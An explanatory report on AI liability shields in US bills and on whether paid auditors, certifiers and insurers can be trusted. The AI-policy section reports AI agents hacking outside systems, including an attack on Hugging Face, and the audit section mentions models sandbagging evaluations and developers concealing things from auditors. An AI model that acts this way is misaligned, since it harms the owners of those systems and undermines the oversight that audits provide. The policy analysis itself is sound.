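The size threshold also creates an odd incentive. A developer whose agent negligently caused $900 million of property damage could have to pay for all of it, while one whose agent caused $1.1 billion would owe nothing. Lawsuits deter poorly when the harm is too large for any company to pay for, but $1 billion is well below that level and only a twentieth of what Trout thought insurers could cover for one company.

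### What supporters and critics argue

Supporters of the RISE Act argue that unclear liability is slowing the adoption of useful AI in medicine, law and other professions. They also want professionals to know more about the tools they use. Lummis told NBC News in a statement that licensed professionals are "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make".

Haykel argues more generally that immunity encourages companies to be open about their practices. Without immunity, a developer's list of known flaws could be used against it in court. This argument is stronger for the RISE Act than for SB 3444, because the RISE Act denies immunity to developers that conceal known flaws from professionals. Legislators can also require disclosure without giving immunity, as California did in SB 53, although developers may then disclose as little as the law allows.

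Pillsbury emphasizes that SB 813 would reduce regulatory uncertainty and involve cooperation between government and private certifiers. Companies like firm A would benefit most from the reduced uncertainty.

OpenAI backed SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, testified for the bill and warned that a "patchwork" of state requirements could create friction without making AI much safer. A company spokesperson said the approach focused on reducing serious risks while making the technology available to people and businesses in Illinois. PPC Land reports that Anthropic opposed the bill.

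The patchwork argument is a good reason to have the same reporting rules in every state, but it does not justify making developers that follow those rules immune from negligence claims. OpenAI later told Politico that it wanted a consistent framework with penalties like those in California and New York, which a state could adopt without limiting lawsuits.

The law professor Gabriel Weil objected that developers need the threat of liability as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which opposes the bill, said 90% of people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question, as Wisor described it, did not mention the conditions developers would have to meet, so the poll may overstate opposition to the bill. The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, said in April 2026 that the final version was "highly unlikely"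 to include sweeping liability relief.

Critics also compared the bill with nuclear law. Nuclear companies are liable for accidents regardless of intent, and federal law led them to set up shared insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance, since insurers would then have a reason to estimate the risks. Weil warned against copying only the financial part of the nuclear system. Nuclear plants must also follow detailed safety regulations, and experts do not yet agree on what comparable AI regulations should contain. SB 3444 would have reduced liability without requiring insurance or an approved level of safety.

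The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI risks, has drafted a model bill that would do the opposite by making developers of the most powerful AI systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories, and that developers use contracts to shift responsibility to smaller businesses that cannot test or fix the model. The argument about evidence fits developers like firm B.

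### The administration prefers existing law

By autumn 2026, the main question in Washington was whether anyone would be liable when an AI agent caused harm. AI companies had disclosed several incidents in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites. In one, roughly 1,000 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

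None of the three shields would clearly have covered that attack. The RISE Act would not have applied because no licensed professional was using the agents to serve a client. SB 813's defense would have mattered only if a court treated the loss as property damage, and SB 3444 would have required at least $1 billion in property damage.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of control. On October 9, the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents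 immediately and repair any harm.

This position means case-by-case review, mostly under negligence law. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would therefore have to prove that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding a model. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI companies, is more optimistic and thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can hold AI companies liable in many cases.

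Hacking by AI agents is harder to fit into existing law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, requires proof of intent, and an agent may break into a system without anyone intending it. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a human and that "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Victims could still try a negligence claim, but few precedents show how careful a developer has to be, or how courts would divide responsibility between the developer and the company using the agent.

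Existing law may therefore be enough for a firm like A, which fears lawsuits even when it has been careful. The law is less likely to change the behavior of a developer whose agents cause harm through a chain of events that no victim can reconstruct.

### Proposals in Congress to expand liability

Members of both parties have proposed making developers easier to sue or prosecute.

| Proposal | Sponsors | When a developer would be liable | Stage |
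| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act | Senators Durbin (Democrat) and Hawley (Republican) | For defective design, failure to warn and other product liability claims | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Senator Blackburn (Republican) | For negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Hawley (Republican) and Murphy (Democrat) | For hacking by an agent, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Announced in September 2026 |
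| CLAIM Act | Representative Trahan (Democrat) | For harm by an agent, even if the developer took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summarizes the oldest of these proposals, which would let injured people and federal and state attorneys general sue. The law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes the bill as a minimum level of protection, because it would override state law only where the two conflict.

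Blackburn's draft would also make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to the harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), another law firm's summary, courts would not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. This rule would partly address the Future of Life Institute's complaint about developers pushing responsibility onto smaller businesses.

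Hawley argued for liability at a Senate hearing on September 30. When an AI product causes serious damage, he said, "It's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Most other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards.

Hawley and Murphy's bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes both civil and criminal liability under the bill. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face a stricter test, because they could be liable for a danger they should have known about but did not. A developer could not escape liability by not testing its model's hacking ability, whereas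 the triage developer might have escaped it by never looking for the flaw. But courts would still have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, so developers would face much the same uncertainty as in a negligence case.

The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would remove that uncertainty by imposing liability regardless of care. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the September hearing, suggested a narrower version. It would hold developers and deployers strictly liable for serious injuries or deaths connected to AI cyber incidents, and would let consumers sue under the hacking law.

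Under strict liability, firms A and B in the invented example would have to pay for every accident, so each would spend $3 million on care, the best amount for society. Firm C would still spend nothing. The total cost of care and expected harm would fall from $24.8 million to $23 million, almost as low as the $22.8 million under the cheapest safe harbor. The example assumes that victims always sue and can prove what caused their injuries, which may not be true for harm by AI agents. It also leaves out useful products that developers might not launch if they had to pay for every accident.

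### Anthropic's bill and the risk of an accidental shield

Anthropic has been promoting its own federal bill. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would let the government block a model's release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess the company and its models. The company could pay the evaluator as long as this did not affect the evaluator's independence.

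SB 3444 would have excused developers for harm on about the same scale as the harm Anthropic's bill is meant to prevent. The effect of Anthropic's bill on liability depends mainly on whether passing an evaluation would bar lawsuits. If it did, the bill would create a safe harbor based on examining the model itself, which is a better guide to safety than a published protocol. If it did not, developers would face both regulation and liability, the combination Shavell favors.

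A federal law could also protect developers without offering a safe harbor. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Most injury claims depend on state law. If the override covered those claims, developers would be protected without having to pass an audit or publish anything, unless the new federal duty let injured people sue. Such an override would also remove much of the existing liability law that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on. Blackburn's draft tries to avoid this problem by expressly preserving the common law, the judge-made rules behind most negligence claims.

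## Who checks compliance, and what keeps the checker honest?

SB 813's certifiers would have competed for developers' business, and Anthropic's bill would let a developer pay its own evaluator. A verifier in this position works for the developer, not for the people a bad model might injure. It depends on the developer for its fee and may lose the next contract if it refuses to give a passing result.

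Legal protection makes a lenient verifier more valuable to a firm. Suppose firm A from the earlier example could get immunity by spending $2 million on certified care. A verifier that passed it without that care would save it $2 million, and A could share the saving with the verifier by paying a higher fee. Expected harm would rise from $5 million to $10 million. Without immunity, A would have no use for a lenient verifier, because if it took no care, a court would hold it liable after any accident and its expected cost would be $10 million.

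Reputation may restrain a verifier, because customers can stop trusting a seal that every applicant gets. But a safe harbor statute gives a certificate legal value whether or not anyone trusts it, at least until an official withdraws the verifier's license.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid verifiers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 many of its most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its license over a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all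 the readings.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants over two years. They chose about half the plants at random and randomly assigned an auditor to each of these. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

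Near the end of the second year, the researchers repeated readings at both groups of plants. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' readings for soot and dust that were just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for soot and dust that were just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
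| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The pollution figures in the auditors' reports bunched at the limit, much as jumbo mortgages bunched at 43% of income. The borrowers' debts really were 43% of their income, but the auditors seem to have invented many of their figures. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants where someone other than the plant had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore came from the new incentives rather than from better auditors.

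Plants with assigned auditors also reduced their pollution, which averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants about six months after the last audit. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Plants slightly over the limit probably had less reason to cut pollution because the regulator rarely punished them severely. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of those cases, but in more than 70% when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

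The experiment could not show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if auditors learned to collude with the people checking them. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

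An AI regulator could copy most of this. Repeating a fifth of all audits would add about 20% to the cost of auditing. The repeat checks might be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first team tested, while a factory's smoke changes daily. Judging the results would be harder, because two teams looking for flaws in a model may try quite different things, whereas two competent teams measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers.

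### Websites that wanted a seal

A lenient verifier can also attract untrustworthy customers. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular websites, some of which carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the company that later paid to settle claims over skipped reviews. An automated service had tested the sites, for example by giving each one a new email address to see how much spam arrived and by installing its software to look for spyware. Of the sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

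The difference held up when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address. It arises because a dubious site has more to gain from a seal than a trusted site does, so dubious sites will apply in greater numbers if the seal is easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require a change from a member.

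TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It could also reasonably object to the measure used, because its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send. Edelman sat on the advisory board of the firm that supplied the test data. The study compared sites with and without seals at a single point in time, so it doesn't show that getting a seal made any site behave worse.

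BBBOnLine, a stricter program, did better. It made applicants join a local business bureau and reviewed them in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. Sites with the seal were no less trustworthy than others, though the numbers are too small to prove that they were more so. The program had a backlog and issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants. AI certifiers could also have to choose between reviewing applicants carefully and reviewing all of them.

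### Breast implants that passed inspection

Privacy seals mostly protected people from spam and spyware. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows what can happen when a verifier misses a physical danger. European law required a private "notified body" to approve the quality system behind each implant. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, which approved the system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times.

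From late 2002, PIP secretly filled many implants with a silicone gel other than the one in its approved design. TÜV checked PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. French health inspectors found the gel in March 2010. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants, and more than 18,000 women in France alone later had theirs removed. PIP went into liquidation within weeks of the inspection, so many women sued TÜV, its certifier.

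Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. A German court dismissed the claim in 2013 because it found that TÜV had not breached its duty of care (CMS, *PIP-case*, 2017). She lost again on appeal. Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU* explains that the appeal court found no contract between her and TÜV, and thought that extending PIP's contract to protect patients would make TÜV's liability unlimited.

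The case then went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or read the manufacturer's business records. But the body had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court also said that the notified body's work was meant to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim damages.

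French courts have gone further. In 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV to pay each plaintiff €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). PIP had bought none of the approved gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV argued that comparing the two figures was not straightforward, because PIP bought many materials for many products and might have been using old stock, and that nothing it knew at the time justified such a check. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that should have led to an unannounced visit. But it overturned part of the ruling because the appeal court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. In two 2024 rulings, the Cour de cassation confirmed that the certifier could be liable, according to Chambers' *Product Liability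 and Safety* (2026).

TÜV's clearest failure was that its auditors looked at PIP's purchasing records but nobody compared them with the production figures. A verifier that only checks whether each document exists can miss contradictions between them. TÜV also announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP time to prepare. European rules now provide for unannounced audits, although TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that a planned reform would largely abolish them. TÜV-Verband represents certifiers, which earn money from audits.

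If the triage developer had immunity, the verifier might be the only company left for the patient to sue. The threat of a lawsuit could make verifiers more careful, but only if they can pay damages. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, another evaluator, at about 15 to 20. Organizations of that size would resemble firm C, which takes no care because it has so little to lose.

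### What an AI audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, which describe how far an outsider can rely on an audit's conclusions. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What it should catch | What it could miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, mainly testing one system from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
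| 2. Moderate | Months or more, with internal documents, samples of test logs and staff interviews | Negligence; selective use of favorable test results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring systems; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
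| 4. Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 only the first level was achievable. According to the paper's forecast, the second would be ready by the middle of the year, and the other two during 2027 at the earliest, if investment began soon. A developer as dishonest as PIP could therefore pass any audit available at the time.

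Even an audit of an honest developer may establish less than it seems to. A level 1 auditor might report that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a model could help with new kinds of cyberattack. This does not show that the model cannot help, because a more skilled team might draw out the ability, and some models may deliberately do worse on tests than they could (sandbagging). At level 2, auditors start to investigate sandbagging and to check whether the model they tested is the one customers are using.

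In the triage case, a level 1 auditor, like SB 813's certifiers, might never test for unusual heart attack symptoms. A level 2 auditor could ask for the developer's own test logs, where the flaw was already on record, but might still miss it by looking at only a sample. A legislature that grants immunity for "an independent audit" without naming a level would encourage developers to buy the cheapest kind.

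An audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or its safeguards, so the paper recommends that certificates lapse automatically after important changes. Automatic lapses would reduce the certainty that is a legal shield's main attraction. A developer would want to know on the day of an injury whether its certificate was still valid, but a court might not decide that until years later.

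Independence requirements also rise with the level. At level 1, auditors need only make standard disclosures of conflicts of interest. At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay, and an oversight body must receive the full report. The cheapest audits would therefore have the weakest safeguards against leniency. The paper says that banning fees that depend on the result is not enough, because an auditor may still hope for future work. It suggests that the money could come instead from insurers, a fund run by the regulator or a levy on the industry. It does not choose between these options, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

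### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now have much closer access than an ordinary audit gives. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

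An evaluator who works alongside staff may hear about a worrying test result that never reached a formal report, which could be a better way to find a flaw like the triage model's than any checklist. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, whereas bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot replace them. *Frontier AI Auditing* warned, before either company's arrangement existed, that evaluators may feel pressure to soften their findings because they need a developer's cooperation to see its next model. Neither company appears to have adopted random assignment or repeat checks by a second team.

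These arrangements also test a checker's honesty less than a safe harbor would. A good report from METR doesn't protect Anthropic from lawsuits, so Anthropic has less reason to press for one than it would if the report barred claims worth billions of dollars.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on January 31, 2027. The first auditors may therefore have to agree with each company on what to check, which would give the companies some influence over how demanding the audit is.

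Finding enough auditors may be difficult. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, including those in government institutes. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. When auditors are scarce, they can turn down a client who wants an easy pass, but new firms that have little expertise and badly need customers may also enter the market.

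### Insurers as verifiers

An insurer has more reason than most verifiers to judge a developer accurately, because it loses money if it is wrong. But insurance also gives the developer less reason to be careful, so Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect.

Suppose an insurer fully covers the triage developer, and injured patients always win their cases. The flaw will cost the insurer $800,000 in expected claims, and the fix would cost the developer $300,000. If the insurer finds the flaw, it can refuse cover until the developer retrains the model, or offer a discount of more than $300,000 for doing so. Either would lower the risk. If the insurer instead charges every developer the same amount per patient, it may collect enough to pay the claims, but the developer's premium will be the same with or without the fix, so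 it gives the developer no reason to retrain the model.

Some insurers have enforced safety codes, audited clients and paid for safety research, as Trout describes. Others have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to fill in forms and hide information that could help someone sue them. Competition can make an insurer as lenient as any other verifier, especially when accidents are so rare that it can collect premiums for years before a large claim.

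Trout expects insurers to add little to safety where customers already punish unsafe products, and to add the most where an accident would be catastrophic and would hurt people who never bought the product. On this view, an insurer might do more to prevent an AI agent from attacking outside computer systems than to improve a triage model, because hospitals can stop buying a triage model that is unsafe.

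For frontier AI, Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally they would all use one specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and none could rely on an insurer it alone owned. A single insurer would not have to go easy on developers to keep them from switching to a rival. Each developer would also have reason to care about the others' safety, because it would share the cost of their accidents. But the mutual would belong to the companies it was supposed to monitor, and they might all prefer mild requirements. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless the government intervenes.

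A liability shield would remove much of an insurer's reason to look for flaws. If the triage developer had immunity, its insurer would owe nothing for the missed heart attacks. The insurer would still want the developer to keep its certificate, so it would probably check that the paperwork was in order.

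## How do liability shields divide safety work between developers and deployers?

If the triage model's developer had immunity, the woman whose heart attack the model missed could still sue the hospital. The hospital would have more reason to take care, because it could no longer expect the developer to pay part of the damages. The effect on patient safety would depend on what the hospital knows about the model's flaw and can do about it.

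Suppose 25 hospitals each send 20,000 patients a year through the model. Each hospital's share of the $800,000 in expected harm is $32,000. If the hospitals don't know about the flaw, their only safeguard is to have a nurse recheck every patient. At $5 a patient, this would cost each hospital $100,000, so none would do it, and under Judge Hand's formula none would be negligent. The developer could have prevented the harm for $300,000, but immunity removes its legal reason to do so, and the patients would bear the loss.

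Now suppose the hospitals know that the model underrates women who have nausea or back pain but no chest pain. If 2% of patients fit that description, having nurses recheck only those patients would cost $50,000 across all 25 hospitals, much less than the developer's $300,000 fix. But if the nurses caught only half of the errors, the fix would still be worth making, because it would prevent the other $400,000 of harm. A developer with immunity might not make it, leaving the nurses' check as the only precaution.

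### When documentation helps professionals

The RISE Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would give developers immunity in return for disclosure and leave doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals to face liability claims. The bill's findings justify the disclosure on the grounds that professionals have a duty to understand the limits of their tools and need clear information to do so.

A warning helps most when it describes a specific error that a professional can check for with little effort. A lawyer who knows that a research tool sometimes invents court cases can look up each citation before filing a brief. An accountant who knows that a tool's tax tables are a year old can check the current rates. But a warning that a tool misses 3% of small tumors is much less useful to a radiologist, who cannot tell which scans it got wrong. She would have to read every scan as carefully as she would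 without the tool, which would remove most of its benefit.

In cases like the radiologist's, documentation can increase a professional's liability without making anyone safer. A nurse who relied on a triage model with no known flaws could argue that she had acted reasonably. But if page 40 of the documentation mentioned the flaw that led to a patient's injury, the patient's lawyer would ask why she had ignored it. A developer therefore has good reason to list every failure it can think of, even if no nurse could remember them all during a shift. But the act requires the documentation to be "clear and conspicuous", so a developer that buried an important warning might lose its immunity.

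The bill would also protect some developers whose products do not work as advertised. It defines an error to include failing at a task that the product is "expressly or implicitly" presented as able to do. A client could still sue over fraud or a knowing misrepresentation, but probably not over an honest exaggeration. Professionals rely on developers' claims when choosing a tool, and a lawyer working alone can hardly test one properly.

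### Moving liability by contract

A hospital that had paid the patient might try to recover some of the money from the developer. Under the RISE Act, the hospital would probably fail, because the immunity applies no matter who sues. The Act's wording might even prevent the hospital from enforcing a contract in which the developer had promised to reimburse it.

Without a shield, developers can get some of the same protection by contract, by requiring deployers to indemnify them (cover any damages the developers have to pay). But the patient never signed that contract, so she can still sue the developer, and the developer bears the cost if the hospital cannot pay. A large hospital can ask for a lower price in return for taking on the risk, though a small clinic may have to accept the developer's standard terms. Colorado's 2026 law and Senator Blackburn's draft bill restrict such contracts.

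Hospitals could also pay the developer to fix the model. The fix is worth up to $32,000 to each of the 25 hospitals, or $800,000 in total, but at least ten would have to contribute to cover the cost, and each would prefer to let the others pay. The developer could avoid this problem by fixing the model first and then charging every hospital more for the safer version. Two recent economic models examine how well this kind of arrangement works.

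### How a weak rule for deployers can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a deployer that adapts it for a particular use. First, a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then agree how to split the revenue. The developer chooses how safe and how capable to make the system, and the deployer can improve it further. Customers pay more for a safer and more capable product. If either firm walks away, neither earns anything.

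In the simplest version, performance plays no part and the firms split the revenue equally. If *d* is the safety level the developer reaches and *t* is the safety of the final product, the developer earns

*t*/2 − *d*²

and the deployer earns

*t*/2 − (*t* − *d*)².

The squares mean that each extra unit of safety costs a firm more than the last. The table shows, in arbitrary units, what the firms would do under different rules.

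| Minimum for developer | Minimum for final product | Safety from developer | Safety added by deployer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
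| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rules, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. If the regulator requires only the deployer to reach 0.40, the developer stops working on safety because it knows the deployer will have to reach 0.40 anyway. The developer earns slightly more, the deployer earns much less, and the product is less safe than without the rule.

Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect here. Under a lower minimum, the developer would earn more by carrying on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum for deployers will backfire however the firms split the revenue, unless one firm takes it all. A minimum of 1.00 for the deployer alone raises safety but leaves the deployer with no profit.

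Minimums for both firms can double safety and leave both better off than they were without rules. The firms would not reach this outcome voluntarily. If the developer chose to raise safety to 0.50, the deployer would still add only 0.25, and the developer would earn less than if it had done nothing extra. The rules assure each firm that the other will meet its minimum. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

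In simulations where the firms chose performance as well as safety, and only the deployer faced a safety minimum, the developer put all its effort into performance and left safety to the deployer. In one example with three deployers, such a rule made two of the three products less safe.

### When a developer passes liability on

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring. In this model, one developer serves several deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers can add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Only the deployers pay for accidents, but the developer still has a reason to prevent them, because deployers will pay more for a safer system.

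Competition pushes deployers to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer's training helps every deployer at once, but the developer may do too little because it receives only part of the value they get from it.

In Tsoy's model, a safety minimum for deployers never lowers safety. If deployers already meet it, nothing changes, and if they don't, the developer does at least as much safety work as before. Laufer and colleagues get a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the negotiation probably matters too. Laufer and colleagues' firms agree on their shares before the developer does any work, so the developer can neglect safety and keep its share, whereas Tsoy's developer negotiates afterward and would get a lower fee if it neglected safety. A hospital that signs a long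 contract before a model is finished is therefore more exposed to a developer's neglect than one that renews its subscription every year.

Tsoy also argues that making the developer liable for accidents does not change safety spending or profits if the law only moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer. Suppose hospitals expect to pay $1.60 per patient in damages, and the law moves $1 of that to the developer. The developer would raise its fee by $1. By the same reasoning, a shield that moved the dollar back to the hospitals would lower the fee by $1 and leave safety unchanged.

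New liability, on top of what deployers already face, can change safety spending in either direction. The incentive to invest in safety is proportional to

(highest price − unavoidable costs) × avoidable accident costs,

where the highest price is the most that any customer would pay for a unit of the product, and avoidable accident costs are those that more safety training can reduce. Suppose the highest price is 100 cents, unavoidable costs are 50 cents and avoidable accident costs are 2 cents. The incentive is then 50 × 2 = 100. A new liability that adds 1 cent of avoidable costs raises it to 50 × 3 = 150. One that adds 10 cents of unavoidable costs and only 0.1 cents of avoidable ones lowers it to 40 × 2.1 = 84, because firms sell less of the product and so gain less from making it safer.

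Neither model includes immunity that a developer earns by following a process. Laufer and colleagues leave out accidents and lawsuits, so safety matters only to customers and the regulator. Tsoy's basic version, in which the developer is never liable, resembles complete immunity, but the developer does not have to publish or certify anything in return. This version also leaves out catastrophes, treats all deployers as alike, and assumes that AI does not drive any of them out of business. Both models assume perfect enforcement.

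The most important assumption in the triage case is that deployers know how safe the developer's system is. If the hospital had not known about the flaw, it would not have asked for a lower fee, and the developer could have left the flaw in place without losing money. This suggests that the disclosure the RISE Act requires would be valuable even without the immunity.

### Five cents' worth of plastic

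A supplier cannot always raise its price enough to cover its legal risk. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* describes the case of Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s, which filed for bankruptcy in June 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

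DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which supplied silicone and had been involved in lawsuits over breast implants, did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many suppliers that kept selling required implant makers to indemnify them and to prove they had enough insurance and assets to do so.

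The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo used patents to measure the effect on innovation. They divided 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow technical categories and compared implant categories with the rest before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients' fears and lawsuits against the manufacturers could have caused a decline there.

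After 1990, the average implant category produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than it would have if it had kept pace with other devices, a fall of 36%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. Patenting by American firms also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily. This makes it more likely that the shortage of materials caused the decline. DuPont's patenting in the affected plastics did not fall, probably because implants were a small part of its business.

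The lost implants may have been worth at least $4.1 billion a year to patients, hospitals and manufacturers, though this estimate does not fully account for injuries they might have caused. The study did not measure how carefully anyone designed or tested implants, so it is evidence about activity level rather than care.

Implants may also be an unusual case. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies in which greater liability was generally associated with more research spending or more patents. In later work, they linked lawsuits against device makers to fewer new products but found no slowdown in patenting.

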